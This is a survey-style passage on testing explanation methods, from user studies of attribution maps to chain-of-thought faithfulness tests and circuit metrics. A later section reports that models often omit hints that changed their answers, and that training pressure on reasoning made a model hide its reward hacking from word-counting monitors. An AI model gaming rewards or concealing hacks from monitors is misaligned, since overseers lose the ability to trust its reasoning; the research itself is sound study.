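Hase and Bansal compared LIME with four other methods on two neural networks. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used tables of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output, such as the presence of a certain word. Decision Boundary edits the input step by step until the output flips. Prototype classifies an input by its similarity to stored examples and shows the closest one. Composite combines the other four methods. The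 participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, so there were 39 tests, with 2,166 predictions in total.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once participants had the explanations. The two middle columns pool both kinds of test, and the last two pool both kinds of data.

| Method | Text | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
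|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations (%) | 62.7 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 63.1 |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant, and even these are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for LIME on tables runs from about 2 to 20 points. With 20 overlapping comparisons in the table, chance alone would produce about one significant result at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The intervals are also wide enough that real benefits could have gone undetected, as Hase and Bansal acknowledge. Prototype is itself a classifier, so its users were predicting a different model from everyone else.

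In one of the failures, the network classified a review as positive, and Anchor attributed this to the word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes, and the network classified it as negative. Anchor's rule describes what happens when "bittersweet" is present, so it didn't help people predict the classification of the edited review.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the system's reasons. Composite was one of the two highest-rated methods on both text and tables, but it raised accuracy on tables by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal checked whether people predicted more accurately after seeing explanations they had rated highly. On text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for tables was almost the same. There could still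 be a modest link between ratings and accuracy, but these results do not justify replacing the prediction test with ratings.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that a language model's explanations helped people predict its answers to altered questions, but how much they helped depended strongly on how the researchers altered the questions. Some studies replace the human participants with language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make predictions without using the explanation.

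### Huskies, leaves and foxes

People may improve between two rounds of the same test simply through practice. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, therefore gave each participant only one condition. They collected data from 1,150 people and analysed about 240 in each of three scenarios, after excluding those who failed their checks. Participants studied five pictures with the network's outputs and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted the network's output on seven new pictures without maps, and went through this cycle three times. The score compares groups:

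Utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

A score above 1 means the explanations helped. One control group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture without using any information from the network.

| Method | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
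| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky result is among the strongest evidence that attribution maps can help people. The network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Participants predicted its output correctly about 62 per cent of the time without maps and about 82 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM. The control map did not help, so the gain did not come merely from having something extra to look at. On the leaf images, which non-experts cannot tell apart by shape, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave smaller but significant gains.

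No method helped with the foxes, a pair of species that the network often confused. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a map shows where the network found its evidence but not what it found there. If a map marks an animal's ears, the viewer cannot tell whether the network responded to their length or their shape. In support of this, the researchers found that maps were less useful when the marked regions looked alike in both classes. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives a similar reason. Its participants predicted the network's output correctly only 60.7 per cent of the time, even with LRP maps.

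Colin and colleagues also compared each method's utility with its deletion score. The relationship was weak and perhaps negative, and the methods that scored best on deletion were not the ones that helped people most. They found this alarming because researchers use deletion to decide which methods to develop. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that such comparisons cannot isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the methods' maps also differ in appearance and complexity. The deletion score is also a doubtful measure of faithfulness. The result is therefore good evidence against using deletion scores to choose a method for users, but much weaker evidence that faithfulness doesn't matter to them.

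### Spotting the model's mistakes

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay participants pictures with the label and confidence given by a ResNet-34 classifier, and asked them to decide whether each label was right. Some participants saw only this information. Others also saw a map from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation (which searches for the pixels that best support the class), or the three training pictures of the chosen class that were most similar according to the network. Another group saw maps from a program that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier.

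The pictures came from ImageNet and from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. A third were pictures the network got right, a third were ordinary pictures it got wrong, and a third were adversarial pictures designed to fool it. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
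| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, participants did significantly better with similar pictures than with Grad-CAM, and the three kinds of map did not differ significantly. Similar pictures can expose a mistake directly. For example, when the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, participants could see that real lorikeets have different colours. On the dogs, participants did significantly worse with either similar pictures or Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation. Most participants could not tell similar breeds apart, and on the adversarial pictures an explanation tended to make them agree with the wrong label.

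The maps look better on ordinary ImageNet pictures, when results are weighted by how often each kind of picture occurs. The network alone, accepting its label whenever its confidence was high enough, made the right decision 80.79 per cent of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.79 per cent, and people with maps did better still, at up to 88.77 per cent. But people with maps of the most prominent object also beat the network alone by at least 6 points. Since those maps hold no information about the classifier, a gain of this size doesn't show that a map has explained the classifier.

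Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether localisation scores predicted people's accuracy on individual pictures. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.22 for overlap with the object's box, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for a pass-or-fail version of overlap. All other correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues used only pictures that the network had classified correctly, so their results don't show whether localisation scores predict how well a map exposes the network's errors.

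*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) mainly examines how willing people are to believe a model's wrong predictions. It reports 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM explanations of bird photographs, they accepted 72.4 per cent of the right predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. Across the four kinds of explanation tested on birds, they accepted between 53.6 and 67.2 per cent of the wrong predictions.

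These figures show that the explanations did little to expose errors, but they can't show that the explanations caused the misplaced trust. Kim and colleagues had no comparison group without explanations. They had hidden the class names to keep participants from using their own knowledge, so such a group would have had nothing to judge by. People may tend to accept a computer's answer even without an explanation. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with adversarial dog images is better evidence of a causal effect, because its comparison group saw the same labels and confidence scores without an explanation.

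Participants in Kim and colleagues' study still wanted the explanations. On average, they would have switched to a model without explanations only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones.

### Predicting the AI and working with it

Prediction tests are cheaper than studies of real decisions, and researchers often hope that their results will also apply to those decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran both kinds of study with the same simulated AI in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. The AI judged whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a given level, and it was right 75 per cent of the time. It explained its judgements either by showing four photographs of similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

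In the prediction task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. They were right 64 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation, photographs or lists of ingredients, and 62 per cent of them preferred the AI that showed photographs. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the food themselves. Most of them saw the AI's recommendation with each kind of explanation in turn, and 63 per cent of this group preferred the lists. But when the AI was wrong, they reached the right answer 63 per cent of the time with photographs and only 48 per cent with lists.

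Preference reversed between the two tasks, and the prediction task did not reveal the difference in people's ability to catch errors. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this to effort. A prediction task forces participants to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can skim it and accept the recommendation. Participants found the lists harder work in the prediction task, so they may have skipped the checking when they could. In a small follow-up study that fits this account, eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which probably made them attend to the explanations, and eight preferred the photographs.

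The study compared only two explanation styles from an invented AI, although repeating both experiments gave the same main results. Whether the explanations count as a success depends on the standard used. People were right 46 per cent of the time on their own, 68 per cent with recommendations and 74 per cent with recommendations and explanations, but even with explanations they did no better than the AI would have done alone.

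### Why the results differ

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps and found benefits, null results and harm. The results depended more on the task than on the attribution method. Maps helped most consistently when people were looking for a bias in the model, as with the huskies and in several of the studies with planted faults. They rarely helped people classify pictures. In one study, participants who estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces presumably already knew where to look, but had trouble judging an age from the wrinkles they saw.

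The effect also depends on whether the model is right. In tasks about the model, maps mostly helped when it was wrong, because they could show it using the wrong part of the picture, while in tasks about the picture they helped only when the model was right. The share of errors in a test can therefore determine its result. Suppose people accept 80 per cent of a model's right answers and reject 60 per cent of its wrong ones. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time, they decide correctly in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 76 per cent of cases. An explanation that persuaded them to accept every answer would raise this to 80 per cent without teaching them anything. If the model were right only a third of the time, the same explanation would lower their accuracy from 67 to 33 per cent.

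Users' prior knowledge also matters. People working with the network did better than the network alone on everyday objects, but on ordinary dog pictures they did worse than the network alone if they saw only its confidence, or its confidence and a map. In a small test by Nguyen and colleagues with 11 machine-learning researchers, even these experts made the right decision only 68.0 per cent of the time when they saw Grad-CAM maps, compared with 76.7 per cent for those who saw similar training pictures. Müller found too few studies of differences between users to say much more.

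A weak comparison can make an explanation look useful. Kim and colleagues also asked participants to pick the right prediction from four, each with its own explanation. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants chose correctly 71.2 per cent of the time when the model was right and 26.4 per cent when it was wrong, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Müller points out that only the explanations distinguished the four options, so beating chance was an easy test to pass. Of the 25 studies that made a stronger comparison, between plain maps and extended maps or other types of explanation, 76 per cent found the plain maps inferior.

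### Useful explanations and faithful ones

Prediction tests assume that people who understand a model can predict what it will do. Colin and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of a linear classifier, which people call interpretable because they can work out its output. Using these tests to judge faithfulness also requires assuming that an explanation that helps people predict the model is faithful.

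Baer and colleagues tested both assumptions by controlling how correct an explanation was. They generated 200-point curves, each with a peak or a valley added at a random place, and told participants that an AI sorted the curves into two classes. The class depended only on whether the added shape was a peak or a valley, but the rest of the curve rose and fell by similar amounts, so participants needed the explanation's highlighting to find that shape. The researchers shifted the highlighting so that it covered 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the correct region. Each of the 200 participants saw one of these levels, practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more.

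| Highlighting on the right region | Average accuracy | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The correctness of the explanations clearly mattered, since participants' accuracy fell almost to the 50 per cent expected from guessing when correctness was 70 per cent. Reducing correctness further to 55 per cent made no meaningful difference, and the comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. A faithfulness score could therefore improve over part of its range without benefiting users. Real explanation methods make errors other than shifted highlights, so accuracy may drop sharply at a different level of correctness for them.

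Even with perfect highlighting, many people predicted the AI's outputs at close to chance. Of the 23 who predicted at least 80 per cent correctly, only 12 could name the rule, while 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some of those 11 may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words, and the others may have predicted the AI without understanding it. People's own sense of understanding was a poor guide, since at 55 per cent correctness 37 per cent of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent at full correctness.

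A false explanation can also be more persuasive than a true one. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid the bias as when truthful ones revealed it. Judging the explanations by people's ratings would have favoured the misleading ones. People can also be confident when they misread attribution maps. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 participants used maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

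The opposite failure is an explanation that is faithful but too complex to use. Colin and colleagues give the extreme case of a complete list of a network's parameters, which omits nothing but which nobody could use to predict an output. A practical example is ProtoTree, one of the models that Kim and colleagues tested. It classifies birds with a decision tree that compares parts of the picture with stored image patches, so the tree is both the model and its explanation. The tree has 511 decision points and overwhelmed participants in pilot studies, so Kim and colleagues had people make only the last two decisions. Participants picked the right bird out of four 33.8 per cent of the time, although 86.5 per cent of their answers about a simple example tree were correct. Part of the reason was that their judgements of which patches looked alike had almost no correlation with the model's (0.06).

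*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* did not accurately show how part-prototype models work, because it hid the strength of each match and grouped the patches by class. The objection is fair, but showing everything would have brought back the complexity that participants could not handle. When researchers simplify an explanation for a study, people's performance measures how useful the simplified version is. Researchers still need to check separately that this version is faithful to the model.

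## Testing the reasons that language models give

Language models can write explanations in ordinary language. The most studied kind is the chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Writing these steps often improves the answer, and they look like a record of how the model reached it.

Software computes an attribution map after a model has answered, so the map can't affect the answer. But a language model uses its own chain of thought as input when producing an answer, so the text may be one of the answer's causes. Or the text may be a post-hoc rationalisation, a plausible justification for an answer the model had already reached. To tell the two apart, researchers have adapted tests first used on other kinds of explanation. They plant a hint in the question, damage the chain of thought, or use the stated reasons to predict the model's behaviour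 in other cases.

### Hints that change the answer

The hint test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin and colleagues (2023). Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran it as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Choose one of the other options at random and add a hint that points to it, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
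3. Ask again, and keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the new chain of thought mentions the hint. If it doesn't, count it as unfaithful.

The test assumes that a faithful explanation must mention whatever changed the answer. Turpin and colleagues concluded from such tests that chains of thought are systematically unfaithful. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, also often left out the hints that had changed their answers. The researchers still considered chains of thought useful for spotting undesired behaviour, but not reliable enough to be the only check. Chua and Evans found in the same year that reasoning models do better on the test than models without this training.

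Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test on three small models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. Besides the professor's opinion, they tried a hint hidden in the question's metadata and another that marked the suggested option with black squares. The test classed at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought as unfaithful for every model, hint and set of questions, and nearly all of them for the metadata and black-square hints. Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, also had high rates, though these fell as low as 65 per cent on one set of science questions.

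The individual judgements behind these figures are unreliable. Another language model judged whether each chain of thought mentioned the hint, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels 80 per cent of the time. But it found only 31 per cent of the real mentions, and only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real. If these three figures come from the same sample, about 16 per cent of the chains mentioned the hint, so answering "no" for every chain would have agreed with the researchers about 84 per cent of the time.

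Zaman and Srivastava mainly object that the test treats an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one. A chain of thought compresses a vast computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. It can omit the hint and still be accurate about the reasons it includes. A model can also mention a hint while checking its answer at the end, even if the hint had no influence on that answer.

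They reasoned that if hints go unmentioned only because the text is short, some of a model's repeated attempts should mention them. They drew 128 chains of thought per question. If n of these led to the hinted answer and c of those n mentioned the hint, the chance that at least one of k attempts mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, Gemma's score came close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the other two hints, more attempts made little difference to any of the small models.

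A score that rises with k is weak evidence for incompleteness, because the score rises whatever the reason for the omissions, unless all or none of the attempts mention the hint. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of mentioning it, 16 attempts give 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81 per cent. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, 16 attempts give 1.6 per cent and the curve looks flat. Zaman and Srivastava argue that such differences between hints are evidence of incompleteness, but they would also appear if some hints were simply more likely to be mentioned than others. In any case, someone who reads only one of the 16 chains of thought won't see a mention in the other fifteen.

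Their second experiment is more informative. It separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from the effect that passes through the chain of thought. Let x be the question and x_h the question with the hint. Let c be the chain of thought written without the hint, and c_h one written with the hint that doesn't mention it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

Direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

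Indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose that without the hint, the model gives the hinted answer with a probability of 0.10. Adding the hint but keeping the chain of thought written without it raises the probability to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.15. Removing the hint but inserting the chain of thought written with it raises the probability to 0.50, an indirect effect of 0.40. Most of the hint's influence would then come through a chain of thought that never mentions the hint.

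With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed significantly from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata hint, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. So these chains of thought influenced the answers.

But a good rationalisation could have the same influence. If the hint leads a model to write a one-sided case for B, and that case makes the model more likely to answer B, the indirect effect is large. The reader still doesn't learn that the professor's opinion prompted the argument. That omission matters a lot to someone checking for undue influence, though it may not matter to someone checking whether the argument for B is sound.

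Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, they argue that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and that researchers should verify them before relying on them. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues want to keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

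### Damaging the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues altered the chain of thought itself in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Sun, Wang and colleagues used four tests of this kind in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026).

| Test | What the tester does | What should happen to the answer |
|---|---|---|
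| Early answering | Cuts the text off before it reaches the answer | It changes |
| Adding a mistake | Puts an error into one step and lets the model write the rest | It changes |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the whole text with dots | It changes |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the first part and lets the model write the rest | It stays the same |

The simplest score is the share of answers that change. For the filler test on M questions, *CASE* (2026), which proposes a way to make chains of thought more faithful, writes this as

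FT = (1/M) × Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ(dots) ≠ ŷᵢ]

where ŷᵢ is the original answer to question i, and 1[…] is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they don't. Sun and colleagues instead measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. If it drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is 0.3, even though the model still gives the same answer.

The first three tests assume that if an answer came from the written reasoning, damaging the reasoning will change the answer. But a model can often work the answer out again from the question. Suppose a question asks how many eggs are left if someone buys three boxes of twelve and breaks five. The model writes that 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 5 = 31. If the tester changes 36 to 46, the model may correct the error using the question and still answer 31. The tester would then judge the original reasoning unfaithful, although the model may have used it before it was changed.

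*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trains small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on an artificial task similar to modular arithmetic, with one intermediate step. When the training data contained few errors in that step, the models relied on the step they wrote to reach their answers. Above a certain level of error, changing the written step barely changed the answer. For a phase of training, the models also became less certain as they dealt with conflicting information in the reasoning, which the paper interprets as a form of self-checking. If an answer stays the same after a written step is altered, the model could therefore be either ignoring the step or checking it, and tests that only alter the steps can't distinguish between the two.

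A changed answer is also ambiguous. Suppose a model settles on B immediately and then writes some plausible reasons ending with "so B fits best". Replacing this text with dots removes the model's only written record of its choice, so the answer may change even though the reasons did not affect it. Early answering avoids this problem by cutting the text before the answer appears. Dots may also confuse a model because it rarely sees them in place of reasoning, much as a grey patch can confuse an image classifier. Zaman and Srivastava use a single set of three dots instead of a long row because they had found in earlier work that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements.

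In many settings, the filler test changed the answer for more than 20 per cent of the chains of thought that the hint test had classified as unfaithful. The share reached 60 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. The two tests therefore gave opposite results for many of the same texts.

### A language model as the predictor

Prediction tests also work for stated reasons, and some researchers use a language model in place of human participants. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* by Yanda Chen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues (2024) introduced an influential version called counterfactual simulatability, which checks what an explanation implies about the model's output on altered inputs. It measures the explanation's precision, which is how often those implications hold, and its generality, which is how much of the model's behaviour they cover.

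Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a benchmark on the precision part. The models to be explained are three agents that play Crafter, an open-world game. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model answers users' questions about an agent's decisions, usually with the help of tools such as SHAP. A second copy of the language model, Qwen3-32B, then acts as the evaluator:

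1. It reads the state of the game, the user's question and the explanation.
2. It writes five predictions. Each consists of a claim from the explanation, a change to the game and the action that the agent should then take.
3. The software makes each change and runs the agent.
4. The score is the share of predictions that match what the agent did.

The agent's own actions determine the correct answers, so the evaluator's opinion of the explanation doesn't count. The table gives averages over 41 scenarios and three runs.

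| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Raw output of the tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model with tools | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, with a general review of its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, with each claim tested (FAX) | 0.46 | 0.97 |

An explanation's fluency did not indicate its faithfulness. FAX, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, splits a draft explanation into claims, tests the doubtful ones by changing the game and running the agent, and removes those that fail. It scored more than twice as high as the best competing method. But the benchmark also changes the game and runs the agent, so FAX in effect uses the benchmark's kind of test before it is scored. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare FAX with a method that could run the agent equally often without targeting specific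 claims.

The benchmark assumes that the evaluator correctly works out what an explanation implies, and that it doesn't use its own knowledge to do so. Kim and colleagues examined the second assumption on three well-known tabular datasets, about diabetes, credit and reoffending. The evaluator predicted whether a change to someone's data would raise or lower the classifier's output, so random guessing would score 0.5. Explanations from a language model without tools scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX. The language model could apparently guess how a typical classifier would behave without any information about the one being explained.

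The researchers then removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it. On the reoffending data, the score without tools fell from 0.78 to 0.54, close to guessing, while the average for FAX barely changed. A high score on familiar data may therefore show only that the classifier behaves as one would expect.

Comparing scores on the benchmark is also fair only if different explanations face equally hard tests. The evaluator derives its predictions from each explanation's own claims, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may get an easier test than one that describes a whole strategy. Kim and colleagues recommend reading the score alongside a separate rating of how informative the explanation is. They ran no study with people, so it is unknown whether FAX would help a person predict the agents' behavior. A smaller evaluator from the same model family, Qwen3-8B, gave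 lower scores but still ranked FAX first, though it may make the same mistakes.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) make a more general objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-Consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. They found that these tests often disagree about the same explanations, and concluded that the tests are better understood as measuring self-consistency, or how well a model's outputs fit together. In the hint and damage tests, the tester changes some text and reads the model's output, so two models that always responded the same way would get the same scores even if they computed their answers differently.

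CC-SHAP estimates how much each word of the question contributes to the model's answer and how much it contributes to the model's explanation. The score is the cosine similarity of the two sets of contributions. An explanation can score highly and still misdescribe how the words affected the answer, because the same words can influence both.

One reply is to change the model instead of the text. Tutek and colleagues (2025) train a model to unlearn the content of one reasoning step, then ask the question again without a chain of thought. If the answer changes, they infer that the knowledge in that step mattered. Zaman and Srivastava applied this test to chains of thought that had failed the hint test. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could evaluate passed.

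The test is fairly easy to pass, since one influential step is enough. It also works only where the model gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought. Most of these cases would count as unfaithful under the filler test, because replacing the text with three dots is almost the same as leaving it out, so the two tests are almost certain to disagree on them. This test measures whether the model's stored knowledge matches a written step, while the filler test measures whether writing the steps affected the answer.

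Unlearning can also do unintended damage. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites a 2026 experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text also changed the scores substantially. Sun and colleagues point out that the method is even harder to use on mathematics and code, because suppressing a number or an operator in one step can disrupt the same operation everywhere else.

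Another reply is that the model uses its chain of thought as input when it produces the answer, so a tester who changes the text changes a real part of the process. This is a good defence of the damage tests and of Zaman and Srivastava's indirect effect as ways to measure how the text affects the answer. It doesn't extend to why the model produced a particular step, which depends on computation that the text may not describe.

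### Testing the tests

Researchers have tried to settle such disputes by meta-evaluation, or testing the tests. In an earlier benchmark, Zaman and Srivastava edited models to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful chains of thought, then checked whether each test rated the faithful one higher. Suppose a tester edits a model to treat Rome as the capital of France. When the model answers a question that depends on this, a chain of thought that names Rome should be more faithful than one that names Paris. The method works only if the edit changed what the model uses to answer.

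Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) designed tasks in which a model's output reveals which intermediate computations must have taken place. The title of their paper, *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, gives their verdict on existing tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls such benchmarks with known answers important, but warns that the answers are tied to particular tasks and constructions and may not carry over to others.

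Other benchmarks rely on judgement. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) includes a prompt telling a language model to act as a "Faithfulness Auditor" and decide whether a chain of thought reflects the internal process behind the answer. A judge given only text can find contradictions and missing steps, but it can't check them against the internal process. Sun and colleagues decided against using human judges for the same reason, which Jacovi and Goldberg gave in 2020.

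Their own framework, FaithMATE, doesn't need an answer key. It trains a model to do well on one test and checks whether its scores on the others also improve, as they should if all the tests measure the same thing. For each question, the researchers sampled several chains of thought and scored them on the chosen test. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. They used Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, with science questions from OpenBookQA and logic puzzles from LogiQA.

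| Trained on | Scored on | Cases in which the score rose |
|---|---|---|
| One damage test | Another damage test | 96 of 144 |
| One damage test | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Damage tests and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 |

If training had only random effects on the other tests, about half of the scores would rise. The tests therefore have something in common, but the damage tests agree less than their similar procedures would suggest. Training on added mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. A model does well on added mistakes if its answer changes when the text does, and does well on paraphrasing if its answer stays the same. Ideally the answer would change only when the meaning does, but the training seems to have made some models more sensitive to any change in the text.

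Sun and colleagues recommend unlearning as the better training target because its benefits carry over more consistently. The share of cases in which scores rose hardly supports this, since it was 83 per cent in one direction of transfer and 85 per cent in the other. The sizes of the gains support it better. On OpenBookQA, training on the filler test raised the unlearning score 83 per cent as much as direct training did, but on LogiQA, training on early answering raised it only 23 per cent as much. The gains were also small. Even direct training raised the unlearning score on OpenBookQA by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

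The researchers also looked at how the texts changed. For a question about a good way to improve health, the model chose a spa trip. Before training, it wrote in its chain of thought that a spa mainly offers beauty treatments and stress relief, which might not improve health, but chose it anyway. After training, it cited the fact supplied with the question, that rest is good for health. Most of the gains shared by several damage tests came from reasons fitting the answer better in this way. This is expected under Parcalabescu and Frank's argument, because a better fit makes a model more self-consistent whether or not the new reasons are the real ones. Sun and colleagues don't claim that their results validate any of the tests, and two tests with the same flaw could easily improve together.

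### Training that changes what a model writes

Training a model on its chain of thought may change what it discloses without changing what it does. One method, verbalisation fine-tuning, trains models to admit to reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task properly. Zaman and Srivastava question how widely the effect carries over, because the tests of the method closely resembled its training data.

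Google reported an example of training that had the opposite effect. To estimate what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning, the company analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

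If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs, from 100 to 126, silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Someone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the problem was getting worse.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

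## Testing claims about a model's internal parts

A chain of thought may not describe the computation that produced it. Mechanistic interpretability looks for that computation inside the network, in its activations, which are the numbers that its components pass to each other as they process an input. Its explanations take two main forms:

- **Circuits.** A circuit is a small set of components and connections that researchers believe carries out a particular task. In a transformer, the components are usually attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and multilayer perceptrons, which process the information at each word separately.
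- **Features.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations using only a few active units out of many thousands. A person or a language model then gives each unit a label, such as "legal terms".

*Features* describe activations in isolation, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, while circuits describe how components interact to produce behaviour.

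### Switching off the rest of the network

The most studied circuit is one that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2, a small language model. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe the usual test:

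1. Run the full model on such sentences and record how much higher it scores the right name than the wrong one.
2. Run it on altered sentences with three unrelated names, such as Gary, Nora and Naomi, and store the activations.
3. Run the original sentences again, but overwrite everything outside the circuit with the stored activations, their average, or zeros.
4. Report the new gap between the two names as a percentage of the original gap.

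If the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John", and the gap is 3 points when only the circuit is intact, the circuit recovers 75 per cent. Many researchers first subtract the gap that remains when they ablate the entire model. With m(C) for the circuit's gap, m(M) for the full model's and m(∅) for the fully ablated model's,

Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

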